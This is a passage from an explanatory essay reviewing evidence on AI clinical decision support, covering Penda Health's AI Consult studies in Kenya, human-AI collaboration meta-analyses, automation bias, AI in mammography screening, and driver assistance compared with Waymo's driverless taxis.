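Korom and colleagues describe several problems Penda had to fix. The developers first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They then ran it whenever the clinician left a field. But if a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field, so the model checked a half-written note and often produced another red alert. The engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering the check.

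They also added the green mark, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was coming. After the launch, replies slowed because many clinicians were using the model at once, so the engineers rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. These changes made the model's advice more likely to arrive while the clinician could still use it, though they did not make the model better at medicine.

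### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates in the last two columns are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

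| Part of the visit | Fall in errors with the tool | Plausible range | Errors without the tool | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 28% of visits | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 57% | 49% |

Even when clinicians had the tool, the physicians reviewing their work found a treatment error in about half of visits. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a programme on better diagnosis, argues that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reductions. A high error rate doesn't bias the comparison by itself, since the same physicians rated both groups. But their definition of a treatment error included failing to advise the patient as well as prescribing the wrong drug, so a 13% fall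 in all treatment errors may not mean a 13% fall in dangerous ones.

A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer looks careless next to one who does. Korom and colleagues also had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes. Its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well.

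OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of its staff were co-authors. The company also took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blind rating leave less room for bias than a before-and-after comparison, but the result still needed an independent test.

The extra checking also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

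### Why clinicians left visits in red

Penda used a measure it called the "left in red" rate to track how often clinicians acted on serious alerts. This is the share of visits in which the model's last response about at least one part of the visit was red. A low rate means clinicians usually changed something after a red alert, or never set one off.

At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. The problem was how the alerts reached clinicians and what clinicians did next. The model replied slowly, and the pop-ups did not always appear. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when the advice was too late.

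In March, Penda began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13% lower in the main period.

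Coaching probably helped, but Penda made the software faster and more reliable at around the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved least, and their rate rose again towards the end.

A clinician can also clear a red alert by rewriting the note without changing the care. Still, the physicians' ratings suggest that the colours tracked treatment errors somewhat. The physicians found such errors in 68% of visits where the treatment response ended red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green. By the physicians' standard, many of the plans the model approved contained an error. For the choice of tests, the colours did not help identify errors, with error rates of 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

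Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red for at least one part of the visit fell from 45% to 35%, while among the others it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the model pointed them out. Clinicians may equally have learned what to include in a note to avoid a red response, such as a full set of vital signs. Recording vital signs is good practice, but the two explanations have different implications for patients, and only someone watching the consultations could tell how much each contributed.

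### Two deaths in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report two deaths during the study, one in each group, and reviewers judged both potentially preventable. UCSF CODEX, however, states that no patients were harmed during the study.

In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The model, running in the background, had produced several red alerts to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died during the first month. The model had recommended reassessing the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw those alerts, because the pop-ups were unreliable then and Penda had not yet started recording acknowledgements.

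Korom and colleagues claim that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 safety reports staff filed, a narrower claim than UCSF CODEX makes. In three of those reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsafe drug in early pregnancy. In three others, it could not have helped because the clinician never entered the relevant facts or the patient left early. Staff file these reports only when they notice a problem, so a subtle mistake that the tool encouraged might never appear in them.

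### The randomised trial

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 provides stronger evidence about patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the study. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

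The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research staff phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helps patients.

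The raw failure rate can be higher with the tool even though the adjusted rate is lower, if the group with the tool saw more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. For example, the tool could cut failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, and the group using it could still have a higher overall failure rate.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
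| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool looks harmful overall because most of its patients attended the clinic with sicker people. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The real trial had a similar imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates for each clinic, so the imbalance is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the reversal. Differences between individual officers could also have contributed.

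The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This count overstates the support for the tool, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics. The adjusted result is the better guide to the tool's effect, but is still compatible with no benefit.

Six patients died during the trial, and an independent review linked none of the deaths to the tool. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says the study shows AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. But in the paper, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

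### Better decisions without better outcomes

Treatment failures did not clearly fall, but the trial's physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the decisions of officers who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes.

The improvement may not have shown up in patients' health partly because treatment rarely failed in either group. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced failures by 13%, the same as the reduction in treatment errors in the 2025 study, a trial with similar assumptions would need roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, puts the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

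Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of good care. In the 2025 study, patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate drugs (8% compared with 12%). Patients may judge a visit partly by whether they leave with medicine. An officer who follows the tool's advice and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could therefore cause a return visit, which the trial might count as a failure.

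Clinical officers also followed much of the advice only in part. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 716 of the officers' responses (71.6%) unjustified. Officers ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed some of it in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. For example, an officer might add a missing test but keep an unnecessary drug.

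This problem differed from the usual one with drug-interaction alerts, where doctors dismiss many warnings that don't apply to the patient. It may partly reflect the trial's design. The researchers wanted to see how the tool performed in routine use, so they added no incentives to follow its advice.

Penda's already high standard of care may have limited how much the tool could help. Its earlier rule-based software and other improvements had raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%, and it regularly audits its clinicians. This explanation fits poorly with the 2025 study, in which physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where clinicians worked without the tool. The two findings are compatible if many of those errors were minor, or if most patients had illnesses that clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

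The group without the tool may also have benefited from it. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers without the tool may have recently used it for eleven weeks. If they had learned to avoid mistakes, as Korom and colleagues believe, the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

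Two weeks of follow-up is too short to detect some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heartbeat. She listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Finding such a defect could greatly benefit a child over several years without changing whether he felt better within two weeks. One case can't show how often this happens, and Njeri said she found the tool's advice helpful only about half the time.

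### Are better notes better care?

All of these explanations assume that the tool improved care, but it may have improved the notes more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues looked separately at several conditions for which they could judge specific actions. They found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the care of malnourished children, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but this could be due to cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer prescriptions.

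*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the difference between notes and care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was less than one percentage point lower for the revised plans. Laboratory results were mixed. The feedback led to fewer malaria tests for people without malaria but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not help the health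 workers find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

University physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written records. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The doctors who had examined these patients found errors only 4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who rate plans from notes, as the Kenyan raters did, may therefore overestimate how much a model improves care.

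Abaluck and colleagues suggest another explanation for the disagreement. Much of it concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the university physicians may have understood the long-term danger better. The health workers' plans in the Nigerian study, unlike those in the Kenyan studies, also did not affect treatment. Even so, the Nigerian study weakens the case for treating better ratings in Kenya as proof of better care. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit to patients, but the ratings don't establish one.

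### What a newer model would improve

Both Kenyan studies of the automatic version used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because clinicians needed the advice within seconds. A better model should catch more of the mistakes in the notes, including some in the plans that GPT-4o marked green, and produce fewer false alarms.

A better model may improve detection more than it improves how often officers follow the advice. Suppose the tool checks every visit and detects 60% of treatment errors, and officers correct a fifth of those it detects. The tool then removes 12% of errors, close to the 13% in the 2025 study. If the model detected every error and officers still corrected a fifth, the tool would remove 20%. If the model still detected 60% but officers corrected 60% of those, it would remove 36%. The 60% detection rate is invented, and the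 one-fifth correction rate assumes that officers correct an error only when they follow the advice fully, so the example shows only how much the result depends on officers' response.

Mistakes in the model's advice can't explain most of the incomplete responses, because physicians considered nearly 92% of the red-alert advice in the trial safe and appropriate. A better model could still earn more trust. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians lost confidence when the first version recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

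Getting health workers to follow more of the advice is also useful only if the advice is good. In Nigeria, the model's recommendations were about as likely to move a health worker's testing and prescribing away from the doctor's as towards it, and health workers were barely better than chance at choosing the recommendations that moved them closer. The model's feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A newer model might close more of the gap, but it would still have only the notes to work from.

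## Whether a person with a machine beats the machine alone

The Kenyan trial compared clinicians who had a language model with clinicians who did not, so its results don't show how the model would have done alone. A hospital needs that measurement to know whether a person should stay involved in a decision the model could make.

### Beating the person and beating the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, an AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time. The AI helped people a great deal, but it made fewer errors on its own.

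The same team repeated the experiment with pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation", and an improvement on both the person and the machine "human–AI synergy". The hotel experiment showed only augmentation, while the bird experiment showed both.

Published claims that AI helps doctors are often unclear about the kind of help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits for people working with AI, but that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and seldom measured what happened to patients.

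### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination's average was 2.3 points lower than the average it was compared with.

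| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
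| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for replacement, and the JAMA essay relies on them. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. That would explain the results for birds and hotel reviews, though it remains a hypothesis.

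The method makes combinations look slightly worse than they are. When a person and a machine are about equally good, which of them scores higher in a given experiment is a matter of chance, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. This bias affects both of the last two rows, so it can't easily explain the wide gap between them.

Later evidence supports this. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

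Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their 2024 meta-analysis in October 2026 with a paper in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. They report that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. Still, the pattern matches that of the 2024 meta-analysis, although the two sets of studies barely overlap.

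Both meta-analyses offer some support for dividing the work. In the first, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average result was positive but could have been due to chance. In the second, experiments with some division of labour had better results than the rest.

A person working with a machine can lose some of the benefit by leaving out its good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical experiment, physicians with an AI assistant scored below the leading models working alone. The physicians left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either their actual answers or the assistant's, because the physicians and the assistant each covered things the other missed.

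### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A person who reviews a machine's answers changes the result only by overriding some of them. When there are two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

A person with a machine can do worse than the machine alone if the person introduces more errors than they fix. Suppose a machine errs on 5% of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer fixes 40% of its errors but spoils 3% of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes 200 of the 500 errors and spoils 285 of the 9,500 correct answers, so errors rise from 500 to 585, or from 5% to 5.85%.

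This reviewer is much better than chance. Someone who overrode 10% of the answers at random would fix 50 errors and create 950. The reviewer is about 13 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the reviewer still creates more errors than they fix. To reduce errors overall, a reviewer would have to be more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one if the machine erred on 20% of cases, and more than 99 times as likely if it erred on 1%.

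Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. The pair then beats both of them if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- when the person overrules the machine, the person is right more than half the time
- when the person gives way to the machine, the machine is right more than half the time

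The first condition makes the pair better than the machine, and the second makes it better than the person.

They also examined data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. The table shows four of the studies, with percentages calculated from the published counts. The last two columns cover only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

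| Task | Errors: clinicians first | Errors: AI alone | Errors: final decision | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 24% | 20% | 23% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 30% | 34% | 41% | 14% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 17% | 20% | 16% | 34% | 22% |
| Growths in the bowel | 23% | 27% | 20% | 77% | 36% |

In all seven studies, clinicians accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice, and their final decisions were better than their first ones. They beat the AI only where their first decisions were already at least slightly more accurate than the AI's. The radiologists reading knee scans rejected 84% of the advice that would have corrected them. Campagner and colleagues call this kind of failure a "dominance trap", in which people struggle to find the errors of a machine that is better than they are.

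Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, and the AI was wrong on 17% to 30% of cases in all of them. By the arithmetic above, a person would find it even harder to improve on a machine that is rarely wrong.

### Whether people can learn when to trust it

Most experiments gave people little chance to learn the machine's weaknesses. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the outcome.

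Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the true effect could still be zero. Explanations may simply persuade people who can't find out whether the AI was right. But none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is harder to provide in a clinic, where the correct answer may arrive late or never.

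Hospital records show that people change how they respond to a machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though individuals varied from accepting nearly everything to rejecting half. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the findings were usually right or because they checked less carefully, and rejection rates alone can't separate these explanations.

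### What wrong advice does

Automation bias is easiest to measure by deliberately giving people bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

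Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained an error, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points. The physicians could choose whether to open the recommendations, and the training did not prevent the harm.

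Both groups had AI, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians would be better off without it. Whether they would depends on how often the advice is wrong. If each wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and 5% of recommendations are wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points, which good advice in the other 95% of cases could easily outweigh. At the trial's error rate of 50%, the good advice probably could not make up for the loss.

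Experience partly protects people from being misled by a machine's errors. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Senior staff who are relied on to catch a machine's errors are therefore still likely to miss many.

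A second machine may help people notice the first one's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians, in which half the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. As with drug alerts, the warnings would probably help less if errors were rare.

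### Who should go first

Evidence is mixed on whether asking people to decide before they see a machine's answer stops them from following it too readily. In a 2026 trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to two groups, both using a customised version of GPT-4 on written cases. One group read the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. The other group answered first, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also compare the doctor's diagnoses with its own and comment on each.

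| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could have been chance. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. The AI alone did not score significantly better than doctors who used it, but the researchers graded only 30 of its answers and had designed the trial to detect differences of about 10 points. They could easily have missed a real gap of a few points.

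Other results favour showing the advice early. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who used an AI while working out a diagnosis did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better.

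These results probably depend on the quality of the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI outscored the unaided doctors by 12 points, so following it more closely tended to raise their scores. In the mammogram experiment, following the AI closely hurt performance when its advice was wrong. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may reduce the benefit of a good AI but protect against a bad one. It also leaves a record of the person's unaided judgement, which the hospital can use to check whether that judgement is getting worse.

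Seeing the person's answer first can also bias the machine. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 3% of the time when it had not seen the doctor's answer and 48% of the time when it had, although it had been instructed to disregard what the doctor had written. A language model used as a check should therefore work out its own answer before it receives the person's. The tool in the Nairobi clinics reads the clinician's notes and diagnosis together, so it may have the same weakness.

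### Alerts that appear only after the person has decided

Most of these experiments gave people advice on every case. Many automated checks instead alert people only when something looks wrong, after they have committed to an answer, so the main risk is that someone will change a correct answer because of a false alert.

When the doctors in Everett's trial revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their score for the diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined are also a reasonable guide to checks. Clinicians reading knee scans changed their minds in only about 1% of cases when the AI agreed with them, so nearly all of its effect came from disagreements, when a check would issue an alert. On this evidence, a second opinion given after the person decides usually improves on the person alone. Whether the pair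 also beats the machine alone depends on how often people are right when they reject an alert.

Breast cancer screening in Germany provides a large test of an automated check on radiologists' work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and for 260,739 of the women, at least one of them used the AI viewer. If a radiologist using the viewer judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

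The viewer showed this alert for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least one alert in eleven therefore pointed to a cancer, while screening detects cancer in only about six women in 1,000. The other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway, and some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

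After adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company that makes the software employed some of the study's authors.

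The viewer also labelled more than half of the scans "normal" before anyone read them, which could have made radiologists less careful. Among scans the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the second rate, those using the viewer would have found about 36, so the label may have led them to miss around 16. These cancer counts are small, and radiologists may have used the viewer for easier scans, but a hospital could avoid the risk by keeping the alert and dropping the label.

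A check can also send its alerts to someone other than the person who did the work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared radiologists' written reports with its own reading of 25,104 X-rays and found 5,289 discrepancies. A separate radiologist reviewed all of them in under five hours and found 47 important findings that the original reports had left out. Fewer than 1% of the alerts were useful, which would frustrate a doctor interrupted by them, but the separate reviewer could dismiss each one in about three seconds and spent about six minutes per important finding.

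Neither study measured the machine alone, but *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Two radiologists and an AI each read scans from 15,356 women, and the radiologists could not see the AI's results until they had finished. If any of the three found a scan suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

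| Who read the scans first | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

The radiologists and the AI together found more cancers than either did alone, mainly because they missed different ones. The total of 115 leaves out any cancer that all three missed, so the table overstates the share of each other's misses that they caught. The gain over the AI alone also required recalling almost twice as many women. The AI was not really working alone either, because radiologists discussed every case it flagged. If every woman the AI flagged had been recalled without that discussion, the total would have been 1,223.

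The type of cancer also affects which arrangement is safer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive, and radiologists caught all four.

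## What happened where machines took over the task

In the breast screening study that came closest to testing an AI alone, radiologists still discussed every case it flagged. Driving is a clearer test, because companies have put both cars that check a human driver and cars that drive themselves on public roads, and police, insurers and regulators all count the crashes.

### Three ways to automate driving

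Automatic emergency braking is an automated check, like Toyota's Guardian. A person drives, and the car brakes if it detects an imminent collision. With partial automation, the car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. A driverless taxi, such as those Waymo runs in several American cities, replaces the driver, as Toyota's Chauffeur was meant to.

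| Arrangement | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Cars without it |
| Partial automation | No clear benefit beyond that of emergency braking | The same models without it |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | 81% fewer injury crashes of all kinds | All human drivers in the same areas |

The braking figure covers only one kind of crash, so the gap between the first row and the last is wider than it looks.

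The 49% comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Its analysts linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. They didn't know how far each car had travelled, so their stand-in for mileage was crashes that the brakes couldn't affect. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that an analysis using actual mileage gave almost the same result.

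Emergency braking cut crashes with moderate or worse injuries by slightly more, 55%. Cars with a version designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists hit them only 8.5% less often. Cars that only warned drivers about drifting out of their lane showed no significant reduction in crashes off the road, while cars that also steered back had 5% fewer. This fits the hospital evidence that a check achieves more when it doesn't depend on someone heeding an alert, though the difference is small. The analysts knew which features each car was built with, but not whether the driver had switched them off, so the true effects may be larger.

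Halving one kind of crash removes a much smaller share of the total. IIHS (2024), the research institute of American car insurers, found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, but claims for damage they did to other vehicles were only 8% lower. The Boston pharmacy's barcodes had the same limitation. Carmakers can cover more kinds of crash by adding more checks, and IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that the benefits grew as Mazda combined several.

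Partial automation did not clearly make cars safer than simpler driver aids did. Rogues with Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no safety features, compared with 54% fewer for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But Jessica Cicchino, who ran the IIHS study, found that the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights.

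In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes caused by leaving the lane. All the cars in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. So far, there is little evidence that driving is safer when the driver supervises an automated system than when the driver stays in charge with an automated check.

### How much safer Waymo's taxis are

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides the best independent comparison of Waymo's taxis with human drivers. The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and removed duplicates and bumps too minor for an ordinary driver to report. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, the taxis had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with an injury. The rate for all these crashes was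 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the taxis had driven relatively little there.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, almost the same as the IIHS figure. The taxis had about 3 crashes with a serious injury, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. The largest gain came at junctions, with 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Emergency braking, the usual automated check on human drivers, mainly prevents them from hitting the vehicle ahead, so much of Waymo's advantage is in crashes that this check doesn't cover.

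Differences in roads probably explain little of the gap. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human crash rate and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its taxis drive. It can't adjust for time of day. Crashes are more common late at night, so the comparison would make a taxi fleet look worse than it is if the fleet did more of its driving then than the average driver does.

Differences between drivers matter more. The human crash rate includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That rate is a sensible baseline for a city deciding whether driverless taxis would improve on current traffic. But a sober professional would be harder to beat, and no public data give reliable crash rates for taxi drivers.

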